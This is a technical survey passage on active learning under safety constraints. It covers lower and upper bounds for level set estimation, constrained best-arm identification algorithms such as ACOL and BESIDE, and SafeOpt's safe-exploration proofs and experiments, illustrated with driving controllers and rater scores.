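
The lower bound applies to any algorithm that returns the correct set with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true weights θ are. For a linear function with Gaussian noise of variance 1, such an algorithm needs on average at least

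2 ln(1/2.4δ) × min over λ of max over x of xᵀA⁻¹x / Δ(x)²

queries. To be sure of its answer, the algorithm has to rule out every other set of weights under which some option would change sides. The rival weights hardest to distinguish from the truth shift f(x) by only Δ(x), and evidence against them accumulates at a rate of Δ(x)²/(2xᵀA⁻¹x) per query. The maximum picks out the option that is hardest to settle. The minimum grants the algorithm the best possible shares, which only someone who already knew θ could calculate. The logarithm is the price of confidence.

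For example, take 41 clips with u spaced evenly from −1 to 1, and suppose each clip's safety minus the threshold is 4(u − 0.025) points. The two closest clips have gaps of 0.1, the next two 0.3, and so on. With δ = 0.05, the factor in front is 4.24. If half the ratings go to the clip at each end, xᵀA⁻¹x equals 1 + u², and the largest ratio is about 1/0.1² = 100. The lower bound is therefore 424 ratings for all 41 clips, the same as for the closest clip alone. If rating one clip gave no information about the others, the formula would reduce to 4.24 times the sum of 1/Δ² over all clips, or about 1,040 ratings.

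Such a bound is instance-dependent, meaning it uses the problem's actual gaps. A worst-case bound, like the one for LSE, assumes every option is as close to the threshold as the nearest one. For the 41 unrelated clips, that assumption raises the number of ratings from 1,040 to about 17,400. Only the instance-dependent bound reflects that a problem needs fewer queries when few options are close to the threshold.

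MELK's own limit, up to a constant, is

(M² + σ²) × min over λ of max over x of xᵀA⁻¹x / max(Δ(x)², ε²) × ln(1/Δ_min) × ln(|X|/δ),

where M is the largest absolute value of f, |X| the number of options and Δ_min the smallest gap, or ε if that is larger. The middle factor is the one in the lower bound, except that the tolerance now caps the cost of close calls. The factor ln(1/Δ_min) reflects the number of rounds, and ln(|X|/δ) comes from dividing the failure probability among the options. M² appears because MELK draws its options at random, so the luck of the draw adds to the noise. All this assumes that f is exactly linear in the chosen features; approximation error adds a further term.

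The two bounds grow at nearly the same rate as the gaps shrink, but their values are far apart because the full theorem has a leading constant of 256. In the example with 41 linearly related clips, the lower bound is 424 ratings, while MELK as written would request about 25,000 in its first round and could use more than five million in total.

Mason and colleagues replaced the proven intervals with ordinary Gaussian-process intervals of three standard deviations in their main experiments, and drew ten samples per round. This version of MELK performed very similarly to TruVaR on random functions over 200 options with high noise. So although the optimality theorem is good evidence about which problems are hard, it is only weak evidence that MELK will save queries in a project with a few hundred ratings.

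### More features and flatter boundaries

Unlike a linear model, which has only a few unknown weights, the boundary in Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* may be any smooth surface. They ask how fast any method can learn it when each query returns a yes-or-no label. Let η(x) be the probability that a rater calls clip x safe. The boundary lies where η crosses one half, and near it |η(x) − ½| grows like the distance from the boundary raised to the power κ − 1. With κ = 1, η jumps at the boundary, for example from 20% to 80%. With κ = 2, it crosses one half at a steady slope, and with larger κ it is nearly flat there. Castro and Nowak consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring the features smooth out any jump.

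If one feature describes the clips and raters' opinion jumps at the boundary, the error of noisy bisection still shrinks exponentially with the number of ratings. The method reweights the candidate boundaries after each rating and tests their weighted median next. For example, assume that at least 80% of raters judge any given clip correctly. An error bound that Castro and Nowak take from Burnashev and Zigangirov then shows that 94 ratings are enough to locate the boundary to within 10 centimetres in a range of 100 metres with 95% probability, compared with ten ratings if raters never erred.

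For d features, let α be the smoothness of the boundary (2 corresponds roughly to bounded curvature) and let ρ = (d − 1)/α. The error is the extra chance of mispredicting a rater's label, compared with the best possible rule. In the worst case it falls no faster than

n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−2)) with chosen queries, and n^(−κ/(2κ+ρ−1)) with random ones.

Existing methods achieve both rates, up to logarithmic factors. With κ = 2, α = 2 and all constants set to 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes the following numbers of queries.

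| Features | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 11 | 10 million | 100 million |

Choosing the queries cuts the number needed by a factor of ten in every row. This factor is the ratio of the two formulas, (1/error)^(1/κ), and it doesn't depend on the number of features because more features raise both counts by the same proportion. A flatter boundary shrinks the saving to a factor of about three for κ = 4, and the saving disappears as κ grows further. If raters are almost evenly split over a wide band of clips, an algorithm can learn very little from their answers about which clips to query next.

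Castro and Nowak achieve the rate for chosen queries by laying a grid of parallel lines through the feature space, running a noisy bisection along each and interpolating between the results. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, use a similar series of one-dimensional searches for a drone that maps wildfire smoke. The drone has to fly to each measurement, so each step covers less than half of the remaining interval, especially early on, when half the interval is a long flight. On real air-quality data, the method had about a fifth of the error of competing algorithms at less than half the cost.

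Choosing queries can also help little in some problems where labels are exactly tied over whole regions. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2021), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, compare two versions of a standard assumption that near-ties between labels are rare. One version rules out such regions, and the other permits them. The difference doesn't affect the rate for random sampling. For active learning, permitting these regions removes the whole improvement in the rate over random sampling when the data points cover the feature space about evenly.

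Suppose there are two features, the slope of the function η is bounded, and the share of near-ties shrinks in proportion to how close they are to a tie. Again with constants set to 1, an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 random queries, or 1,000 chosen ones if there are no tied regions. If tied regions are possible, chosen queries also take 10,000 in the worst case. Testing a tied region doesn't help, because either label is equally good there, but an algorithm cannot distinguish an exact tie from a slight preference, so it keeps testing.

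Kpotufe and colleagues trace the savings of active learning to two sources. An active learner can stop testing where the answer is clear, and it can test the boundary evenly even if random data rarely falls there. Tied regions undermine only the first. When the data is uneven, the worst case in the same example takes 100,000 random queries but 10,000 chosen ones, with or without ties. Recordings of ordinary traffic are probably uneven in this way, since most show nothing close to dangerous. The results concern only rates, so active learning may still reduce the number of queries by a constant factor on evenly spread data.

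### Knowing when to stop

The natural rule is to stop once every option has been classified as above or below the threshold. In experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, the budget often ran out before this happened, because some options were too close to the threshold to classify in time given the noise.

Their alternative labels each option with the most probable of three statements: that f(x) is above h, that it is below h, and that it is within ε/2 of h. Let r(x) be the probability that this label is wrong. The next query goes to the option with the largest r(x), and the run ends once the sum of r(x) over all options is at most δ. The probability that at least one label is wrong cannot exceed this sum, so all the labels are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

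The rule also gives a lower bound on the F-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of options labelled safe that are safe with the share of safe options that the algorithm found. If the algorithm labels 40 options "safe" and 10 "near the threshold", the F-score is at least 80/90 = 0.89 with the same probability.

This δ is a weaker guarantee than MELK's, which holds for any fixed f that fits the model. Like LSE's, it is a probability over functions drawn from a Gaussian process, so it is only as good as the kernel. LSE's proof assumes that the kernel is known, whereas Ishibashi and colleagues re-estimate the kernel's settings after every query. The tolerance ε can also be wide. They derive it from a minimum number of observations per option, which they set to five. For 400 options and δ = 0.01, their formula gives a band of up to 1.9 noise standard deviations on either side of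 the threshold. If the noise in raters' scores has a standard deviation of one point, clips with true scores anywhere from 3.1 to 6.9 could be labeled "near the threshold".

The tests covered three standard test functions and measurements from two silicon ingots, where the aim is to find regions too contaminated for solar cells. The method generally stopped once the F-score had levelled off. A rival rule, which stops when simulated F-scores pass 0.95, sometimes stopped while the true score was still rising. No selection rule clearly beat the simplest baseline, which always tests the point with the largest σ(x). MELK often ended with a lower F-score than the others because it never revisits a classification. On problems like these, a good stopping rule saved more queries than a sophisticated selection rule.

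### When the options form a continuum

LSE, TruVaR and MELK work through a finite list of options, which has to be very long to finely cover several continuous features such as speed and distance. Shekhar and Javidi calculate that the earlier Gaussian-process methods, run on grids fine enough for their guarantees to hold, need computing time of at least order n²ᴰ⁺³ for n queries and D features. With six features, that is n¹⁵.

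Their own algorithm divides the space into cells and keeps a bound on how much f can vary within each. It tests a cell's centre again if noise still adds more uncertainty than this variation, and otherwise splits the cell. It drops cells far from the boundary while they are still large, so it finely divides only the region near the boundary. A simplified version takes computing time of order n⁴ + Dn for n queries. For a function drawn from a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel, the largest gap of any wrongly sorted option falls roughly as n^(−1/(D̃+2)), where D̃ is the dimension of the region near the boundary and is at most D. If D̃ is 2, halving this error takes 16 times as many queries.

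*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) also does without cells. Its algorithm, C2LSE, tests the point with the largest value of σ(x)/max(ε, |μ(x) − h|). The ε in the denominator prevents it from staying forever at a point whose prediction lies on the threshold. After a number of queries proportional to β²γ/ε², the same form as for LSE, any point still undecided lies within 2ε of the threshold. This guarantee holds for each point separately, with 95% probability if β = 1.96, whereas LSE's covers all the options at once. Among 1,000 clips, C2LSE's guarantee would therefore allow about 50 errors on average.

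C2LSE had higher F-scores than the straddle rule, LSE, TruVaR and a fourth method in experiments on six problems, one of which was to find car designs that keep a measure of head injury below a limit. The advantage was largest where the target region consisted of small islands covering about 8% of the space, and slight where the region was large and connected. The other methods tended to find one stretch of boundary and keep sampling near it.

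Ishibashi and colleagues found hardly any difference between query rules. The shape of the target region may explain part of their disagreement with Ngo and colleagues. Tuning may explain some of it too, since Ngo and colleagues selected ε for C2LSE from five values but ran the rival methods at their recommended settings. On the islands problem, a small ε kept C2LSE's queries close to the boundary it had already found, while a large ε sent them far from any boundary. The right value depends on the number and size of the islands, which the user doesn't know in advance.

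## Must the whole boundary be learned, or only the part that affects the decision?

Level set estimation classifies every option, but a car maker that has to pick one controller can ignore any that is slower than one already known to be safe. Lindner and colleagues formalize this problem as constrained linear best-arm identification (an "arm" is an option in the bandit literature). Each option has a known reward r(x), such as a short travel time, and an unknown safety value that is linear in its features, f(x) = θᵀx. The learner may test unsafe options. It must then name the option with the highest reward among those with f(x) ≥ h, and be right with probability at least 1 − δ.

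### Which options affect the answer

Let x* be the safe option with the highest reward, so every option with a higher reward is unsafe. A mistake about safety can therefore change the answer only if the learner wrongly rejects x* or wrongly accepts one of the more rewarding options. Whether an option with a lower reward than x* is safe does not affect the choice.

As in the lower bound for mapping the whole boundary, the learner has to rule out every set of weights that would give a different answer. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², this takes on average at least

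2σ² ln(1/2.4δ) × min over λ of max over x with r(x) ≥ r(x*) of xᵀA⁻¹x / Δ(x)²

queries. As before, λ(x) is the share of queries that option x receives and A = Σ λ(x)xxᵀ. Each relevant option costs its uncertainty divided by its squared gap. The formula differs from the one Mason and colleagues derived only in the set of options over which the maximum runs.

A classic result by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees that some choice of shares keeps xᵀA⁻¹x at or below the number of features d for all options at once. The min-max term therefore never exceeds d/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap of any option. For d = 10, Δ = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, the worst case is

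2 × ln(1/0.12) × 10/0.05² = 4.24 × 4,000 ≈ 17,000 queries.

As with a single option, the noise and the gap affect the figure only through their ratio. If σ drops from 1 to 0.05, the figure falls from 17,000 to 42. If raters' scores vary by about one point and the smallest gap is half a point, the figure is 170.

The number of queries saved by knowing the reward depends on where x* ranks. Suppose there are ten controllers that share no features, each with a gap of 0.05. If only the slowest is safe, all ten are relevant and the bound is 17,000 queries. If the fastest is safe, it is the only relevant one and the bound is 1,700. Mapping the whole boundary takes 17,000 queries in both cases.

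The saving can also be small. Suppose the 41 clips in the earlier example come from 41 controllers, and controllers that follow the car ahead more closely are faster. The best safe controller is then right next to the boundary, and every faster one is relevant. If the controllers share no features, the bound drops only from about 1,040 ratings to 940. If safety is linear in distance, the bound doesn't drop at all, because the decision depends on the controller that is hardest to classify. Trade-offs between speed and safety often look like this, so knowing the reward helps most when some slow options are also hard to classify.

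### ACOL, round by round

Lindner and colleagues' main algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps an uncertain set of options that could still be the answer. This set starts with every option. Round t has five steps.

1. Design. As in MELK, the algorithm chooses the shares λ that minimise the largest value of xᵀA⁻¹x, here within the uncertain set. Call this minimum ρ.
2. Round length. With unit noise, it makes about 2²ᵗ⁺³ × ρ × ln(|X|t²/δ²) queries in these shares, where |X| is the number of options.
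3. Estimate. It fits the weights to this round's answers alone and computes an interval for each option. The round length ensures that no interval in the uncertain set is wider than 2⁻ᵗ.
4. Elimination. It removes options whose interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, and records the safe ones as certified. It also removes every option with a lower reward than the best certified one, whether or not that option is safe.
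5. Stopping. If the uncertain set is empty, it returns the certified option with the highest reward. Otherwise it starts the next round.

Unlike a method that maps the boundary, ACOL eliminates options that are less rewarding than one it has already certified as safe. Until it has certified an option, it keeps even low-reward options of doubtful safety in the uncertain set, because any of them might be the only safe one.

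The intervals halve in width each round, so with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm stops after about log₂(1/Δ) rounds. The total number of queries is at most d/Δ², up to constant and logarithmic factors, which matches the worst case of the lower bound. The two bounds may differ on a particular problem, because the lower bound includes only options at least as rewarding as x*, and x* is unknown when the algorithm starts.

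The constants and logarithms matter a great deal in practice. For the ten controllers of which only the slowest is safe, the rounds add up to about 1.2 million queries if every controller stays uncertain to the end. A typical run would stop a round earlier, after about 250,000 queries, still about fifteen times the lower bound. Roughly a quarter of those 250,000 answers come from early rounds and are not used in the final estimate.

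ACOL discards earlier answers because they influenced the choice of later queries, and its narrower, fixed-query intervals don't allow that. A second algorithm, G-ACOL (G for "greedy"), keeps every answer. It always tests the option in the uncertain set with the widest interval, then updates all the estimates and checks whether it can stop. This requires the wider adaptive intervals, so its guaranteed bound on the number of queries is larger by a factor of about d. However, a user can interrupt it at any time and take the best option certified so far.

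### What the algorithms needed in tests

One of Lindner and colleagues' artificial problems has ten features and eleven options. Nine options are clearly safe but have no reward, and each depends on its own feature. The other two depend on the tenth feature and lie on either side of the safety boundary, each 0.05 from it. The unsafe one has the higher reward, and the safe one is the correct answer. Adding more irrelevant features increased the number of queries needed by random testing and by a fixed design that treats all options equally. ACOL didn't need more queries because it soon stopped considering the irrelevant options.

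That result is weaker evidence for learning only part of the boundary than it may seem. The nine irrelevant options are easy to classify because each has a gap of 1. With ideal shares, the min-max term is 400 for the decision and 409 for the whole boundary. Most of ACOL's advantage therefore comes from not retesting options it has already settled, and MELK doesn't retest settled options either.

In another set of problems, the options were random points on a sphere and the safety weights were the difference between the two closest points. ACOL again needed the fewest queries of the practical methods with a guarantee, and it came close to an oracle that chose its queries using the true safety values. G-ACOL with its proven intervals did worse than ACOL on both kinds of problem.

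The results changed when the researchers replaced the proven multiplier of √(xᵀV⁻¹x) with ½, a value they had found with a little tuning by hand on the problem with irrelevant features. G-ACOL then needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than ACOL and still always found the right option. The lack of errors is unsurprising, because the noise in these tests had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so even the hand-tuned intervals reached ten standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

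The driving test uses a simulated three-lane highway with one other car. Each controller is a fixed sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands and is rewarded for staying close to a target speed. The hidden safety function is a weighted sum of offences such as leaving the road, speeding, driving backwards and getting too close to the other car, and a controller is safe if its total stays below a limit. The learner picks a controller and receives a yes-or-no answer about whether it is safe.

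ACOL needed about 100,000 answers to find the right controller with its guarantee. With hand-tuned intervals, the best methods needed about 1,000. At ten seconds per answer, a rater would need about 280 hours for the former and less than three for the latter.

A computer, rather than people, generated these answers at random, with a probability that was exactly linear in the features, so the test did not check the linearity assumption, which is the one most likely to fail with real raters. The reduction of two orders of magnitude also comes without a guarantee. When the researchers varied the multiplier, the methods always found the right controller above a certain value but not always below it. The researchers could locate that value because they knew the right controller and could repeat the experiment many times, but a team with real raters can do neither.

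A multiplier that works well for one kind of answer also may not work for another. In the artificial problems, a multiplier of ½ gave ten standard deviations of the noise. With yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and −1, the noise can have a standard deviation of up to 1, so the same multiplier may give only half a standard deviation.

### Reusing the constraint for a new task

Many systems express safety as a penalty subtracted from the reward. Lindner and colleagues compared this with a hard constraint in three versions of the driving task. In the basic version, the car should keep a target speed. In another, it should pull over to the right-hand lane. In the last, it should again keep the target speed, but three vehicles block the road.

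The best penalty size differed between the three versions. A penalty that worked well in the basic version was so strong in the second that the car did not pull over. When the road was blocked, the same penalty was too weak, and the car tried to drive through the gap between the vehicles to keep up its speed. With the constraint, the car pulled over safely in the second version and stopped when the road was blocked, with no adjustment. In all three versions, even the smallest penalty in the search that made the car safe gave a lower reward than the constraint did.

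The comparison used the true safety function, not a learned one, so it did not test reusing a constraint learned with ACOL for a new goal. If ACOL learns about safety while the goal is speed, it may save queries by dropping a slow controller without finding out whether that controller is safe. If the goal then changes to comfort, the dropped controller may be the best candidate, with its safety still unknown. The old answers help to estimate the weights, but the learner will probably need new ones. A team that expects to reuse a constraint for many tasks therefore has a reason to map more of the boundary than the first task requires.

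### When the reward is unknown too

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the reward is known. Each query returns a noisy reward and a noisy reading for every safety constraint. The paper's algorithm, BESIDE, can dismiss an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than a certified one, whichever is easier to show.

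They illustrate this with three unrelated options. Option 1 is clearly safe and much better than option 3. Option 2 is almost as good as option 1 but clearly unsafe. Option 3 is only just unsafe. BESIDE certifies option 1 as safe, rejects option 2 as unsafe and rejects option 3 as worse than option 1. If option 1's safety margin, option 2's safety violation and option 3's reward shortfall are each 0.5, the number of samples needed is proportional to 3/0.5² = 12. If option 3 were unsafe by 0.05, proving it unsafe would add 1/0.05² = 400 to that figure. Proving that option 2 is worse than option 1 would add the same amount if their rewards differed by 0.05.

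When options share features, comparing their rewards and learning which are safe require different queries. Suppose the reward depends on one feature and safety on another, and two options differ mainly in the first. A design for comparing rewards then spends nearly all its queries on the first feature and learns very little about safety. Camilleri and colleagues construct a case in which such a design needs on the order of 1/ε³ queries for tolerance ε, while their algorithm, BESIDE, needs 1/ε². With ε = 0.05 and equal constants, the reward design needs twenty times as many queries. A design for safety alone is also inefficient on some problems, so BESIDE uses both designs in every round. It halves its tolerance after each round.

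The guarantee allows some error in safety as well as reward, so the final choice may fall short of the safety threshold by up to ε. Allowing this error keeps the worst case to about d/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the number of queries grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. In a test with 100 options, BESIDE needed about half as many queries as a method that first determined whether each option was safe and then looked for the best. A simplified version for training classifiers under a limit on false discoveries needed about half as many labels as random sampling on two datasets.

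Sometimes the number of queries is fixed and the aim is to make an error as unlikely as possible. Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, show that the error probability after T queries falls like exp(−ΓT), and their algorithm attains the largest possible Γ in the limit of many queries. In the formula for Γ, the evidence on safety and the evidence on reward add up for an option that is both unsafe and worse than the best safe one, because the learner must be wrong about both to choose it. The learner can also reject the best safe option by wrongly believing that it is unsafe, even when no other option looks better.

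Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits*, used a fixed-budget method to choose among 100 prompts for a language model that summarises news articles. They sought the prompt whose summaries best matched reference summaries, subject to a constraint on length. In the two most favourable of their four settings, the method reached more than 80% and more than 90% of the best permissible prompt's score, while testing every prompt equally often reached 20% to 50%. A prompt counted as permissible if it reached 90% of the threshold, so these results allow small violations of the constraint.

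### Several constraints at once

ACOL handles a single constraint. In the driving test, this meant adding all the offences into one total, so a controller can pass despite briefly coming too close to another car if it commits few other offences. A separate limit for each offence would prevent this.

When an option must satisfy several separate constraints, accepting it takes more testing than rejecting it, because one violation is enough to reject it. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies this case for unrelated options. Its motivating example is drug discovery, where separate experiments measure a drug's potency, toxicity and solubility. If there are three constraints, each with a gap of 0.25, showing that an option is safe contributes 3/0.25² = 48 to the lower bound. An unsafe option contributes only 1/0.25² = 16 if it violates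 one constraint by that margin, and less if the violation is larger.

The algorithm concentrates on the two options whose performance is hardest to tell apart. It measures the performance of each and also tests the constraint that the option seems most likely to break, unless the option has already passed every constraint. As δ approaches 0, the number of queries matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. At an ordinary δ such as 0.05, the learner also needs queries to find out which constraint an unsafe option breaks most clearly, and no existing lower bound accounts for these queries well.

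The table compares Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm with three simpler strategies on problems with five options and three constraints. Each entry is the number of tests a strategy used relative to the number their algorithm used, averaged over ten runs.

| Problem | Settle safety first | Settle performance first | Run all tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every better option is unsafe | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 |
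| Every option is safe | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| A mixture of the two | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 |

Each fixed order needs the fewest tests when it suits the problem, but more than three times as many when it doesn't. The adaptive algorithm never needs many more tests than the best fixed order, which is useful because the user rarely knows in advance which kind of problem it is.

Sometimes the solution is a mixture of options, such as a plan to use one controller on 70% of trips and another on the rest. According to *Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023), known constraints can make the best mixture either easier or harder to find. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) considers unknown constraints, where the minimum number of queries depends on which constraints limit the solution, but the learner has only noisy estimates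 of them.

The constraints may also belong to different people. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), each person accepts only the options on one side of a personal boundary, and the task is to find an option that everyone accepts. The algorithm needs to learn the boundaries of only the few people whose demands rule out options that the others would accept.

People can also say what is wrong with an option instead of only rejecting it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) proves how much this can help when a user has a few hidden requirements among many candidates. If the feedback only reveals whether a proposed requirement is wrong, the number of requirements to test grows with the number of candidates. If it also names a missing requirement with probability p, the number to test grows with the number of true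 requirements divided by p. For 1,000 candidates, three true requirements and p = ½, this means testing on the order of 6 requirements instead of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the algorithm never extracts a false requirement from the feedback. In practice the algorithm can misread a comment, so it treats each extracted requirement as a suggestion and tests that requirement several times before adopting it.

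## How can the safe set grow without testing anything unsafe?

MELK and ACOL test the most informative option, whether or not it is safe. That is unacceptable if the driving agent has to drive every clip on a real road before anyone can rate it. In that case, the learner can test only options it has already certified as safe. It starts with the seed set, and each answer may let it certify a few neighbouring options, which it can then test.

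### How far certification can spread

Consider a learner that knows only the Lipschitz constant L and certifies options by the Lipschitz rule. If it can measure f only to within ε, it has to subtract ε, as well as L times the distance, from each measured value. Sui and colleagues turn this into a reachability operator, which takes a set S of safe options and adds everything the learner could certify by measuring f throughout S:

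R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L × distance(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

The learner can then measure the new options and apply the operator again. Repeating this until no new options are added gives the reachable set.

For example, at a fixed car speed, the score might rise by 0.05 points per metre of following distance and cross the threshold of 5 at 37 metres. The learner has only the bound L = 0.1 points per metre on the slope, and its seed is at 77 metres, which scores 7. With perfect measurements, the margin of 2 points certifies every distance down to 57 metres. The score there is 6, which certifies distances down to 47 metres, and the next round reaches 42. Each round halves the remaining distance to the boundary.

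With ε = 0.5, the first round certifies distances only down to 62 metres, and the second down to 54.5. Later rounds approach 47 metres but never pass it, because the margin there is half a point, the same as the measurement error, so ten metres of safe following distances stay uncertified.

No method with the same knowledge can certify any option x outside the reachable set as safe. For each such x, there is a function that agrees with f to within ε on the whole reachable set, never changes faster than L and is below h at x, and the learner cannot rule this function out.

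### Why a second island stays out of reach

Safety does not always increase steadily with a single number. Suppose the car is about to overtake on a country road while another car approaches, and x is the time in seconds at which it pulls out. If it pulls out before 2 seconds, it finishes overtaking in time. After 8 seconds, the oncoming car has passed. Pulling out at any time in between is unsafe, so the safe set consists of two separate intervals. The seed is 11 seconds, in the later interval.

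The learner can't certify any moment on the earlier island from the later one, however accurately it measures the later one. To certify a moment x on the earlier island from a moment x′ on the later one, it would need f(x′) − L × distance(x′, x) to be at least h. Every moment between them is closer to x′, so all of those would be certified too. But some of them are unsafe, and an unsafe moment can't be certified if L is valid. The argument also works with several features, because certifying x from x′ certifies every point on the straight line between them.

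A learner given more information than L can sometimes cross the gap. If f is known to be a quadratic function of x, which is a linear model with the features 1, x and x², noise-free scores at 9, 10 and 11 seconds determine the whole curve, including the earlier island. Noisy scores make the prediction much less accurate. To predict the score at 1 second, the model multiplies the three measured scores by 45, −80 and 36 and adds the results, so measurement errors grow about a hundredfold. If one rater typically differs from the panel by a point, reducing the prediction's standard deviation to half a point takes about 39,000 ratings at each of the three moments. These ratings also couldn't be used to check whether the true curve is quadratic, because a quadratic passes through any three scores.

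### SafeOpt, line by line

In the original SafeOpt, one function f is both the safety value and the quantity to maximise. For example, a patient's muscle response to stimulation should never fall below some level and should ideally be as strong as possible. The user supplies a list of options, a kernel, the Lipschitz constant L, the threshold h and a seed set. Each round has five steps.

1. Update the intervals, keeping each option's tightest bounds so far. Seed options start with a lower bound of h.
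2. Certify. New options join the certified set by the Lipschitz rule, based on the updated lower bounds.
3. Find the expanders. A certified option is an expander if it would certify at least one new option should its true value equal its upper bound.
4. Find the maximisers. These are the certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the certified set, so any of them could be the best option.
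5. Test the expander or maximiser with the widest interval.

The user can stop once no expander or maximiser has an interval wider than ε. SafeOpt then recommends the certified option with the highest lower bound.

The table shows one round with three certified following distances. L is again 0.1 points per metre, and the next candidate for certification is 50 metres.

| Distance | Interval for the score | Width | Expander | Maximiser |
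|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 6.8 to 7.4 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| 70 m | 6.0 to 7.2 | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| 60 m | 5.1 to 6.5 | 1.4 | yes | no |

The clip at 60 metres can certify 50 metres if its lower bound is at least 6, which its interval allows. The clip at 80 metres would need a lower bound of at least 8, which its interval rules out. SafeOpt tests the clip at 60 metres because its interval is the widest. A learner that searched only for high scores would have no reason to test that clip, since it cannot have the highest score of the three.

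### Why every test is safe

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, write out the safety proof, which goes by induction. The seed options are safe by assumption. Now let every option certified up to the previous round be safe, and let x join in this round. Some certified option z must have brought it in, so

h ≤ ℓ(z) − L × distance(z, x) ≤ f(z) − L × distance(z, x) ≤ f(x).

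The first inequality is the certification rule. The second holds because the interval for z contains f(z), and the third holds because f cannot fall at a rate greater than L. So x is safe. Since SafeOpt tests only certified options, every test is safe.

Only the second inequality is probabilistic. It holds for all options and rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The kernel, the noise model and the norm bound B matter for safety only because they make this inequality true. If L is wrong, the third inequality can fail even when every interval is correct. An unsafe option added to the safe set this way cannot cause others to be added, because a correct lower bound for it lies below h, but SafeOpt may still test it.

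### How many tests it takes

Prajapat and colleagues bound the number of tests in a few lines. Their learner may test any certified option whose interval is at least ε wide, and it stops when there are none left. An interval has width w = 2βσ(x) at most. A test of x yields ½ ln(1 + σ(x)²/λ) of information about f, where λ is the noise variance. If the variance before any test is at most 1, the squared width is at most a constant times this information:

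w² ≤ Cβ² × ½ ln(1 + σ(x)²/λ), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ).

Now add this up over n tests. The left side comes to at least nε², because the learner never tests an interval narrower than ε. On the right, the information from all the tests together cannot exceed the information gain γ. Therefore

nε² ≤ Cβ²γ, or n ≤ Cβ²γ / ε².

The squared widths at the tested points sum to at most Cβ²γ, and each test adds at least ε². Since β and γ grow with n, the bound is finite only if β²γ grows more slowly than n, which it does not for very rough kernels.

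With two features, unit noise, B = 2, δ = 0.05 and Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, the bound for ε = 0.5 is about 22,000 tests. Apart from the constant, it has the same form as the bound for LSE, which may test unsafe options. Restricting the learner to safe tests therefore does not worsen the rate, but the learner estimates f to within ε only on the certified set, while LSE classifies every option.

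SafeOpt's own theorem is weaker because it multiplies the bound by the number of reachable options plus one. Its proof restarts the count whenever the certified set grows, and in the worst case the set grows by one option at a time. With 41 reachable clips, the bound is at least 42 times as large. Listing following distances every centimetre instead of every metre would multiply it by about another hundred, although the problem would hardly change.

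Prajapat and colleagues avoid this factor by adding up information over the whole run, whether or not the safe set grows. Their argument also applies to SafeOpt if, before each test, SafeOpt repeats the certification step until no more options can be added to the safe set. The factor is therefore a weakness of the older proof and a poor guide to how SafeOpt performs.

### SafeOpt on random functions, films and spinal cords

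Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler rules. GP-UCB, the optimisation algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues, tests the option with the highest upper bound, regardless of safety. Safe-UCB also tests the option with the highest upper bound, but chooses only among options certified as safe.

The first comparison used 100 random functions on a grid of 50 by 50 options, with 100 safe starting points for each function and 100 tests per run. On average SafeOpt found better options than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck because it passed over low-scoring options that were only just safe, and it needed to test those to reach better ones. GP-UCB could cross unsafe regions, so on average it found better options than the best one that could be reached safely. The functions came from a Gaussian process, so this experiment checks that SafeOpt works when its assumptions hold but doesn't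 test the assumptions themselves.

The second comparison used MovieLens-100k, a public set of film ratings with 943 users and 1,682 films. A recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings. The researchers used some users' ratings to describe each film by 20 features and to form a prior for new users' tastes. Each algorithm then made up to 300 recommendations to a new user, choosing only among films the user had rated.

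GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation much sooner than the other two. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5, the top score. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Restricting recommendations to rated films probably made the task easier, since people tend to watch films they expect to like.

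The third comparison used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode placements. Each option was a placement of the positive and negative electrodes, and a response below the threshold counted as unsafe. GP-UCB soon tested an unsafe placement, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set. The researchers had already fitted the kernel to similar experimental data, which gave the algorithms a better initial model than they would have for an unfamiliar animal.

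SafeOpt and Safe-UCB performed similarly on both real datasets, though SafeOpt reached slightly more films. These results are good evidence for testing only certified options, but weak evidence that expanders help. The evidence for expanders comes mainly from the tests on random functions.

### Expanding first, or testing for information

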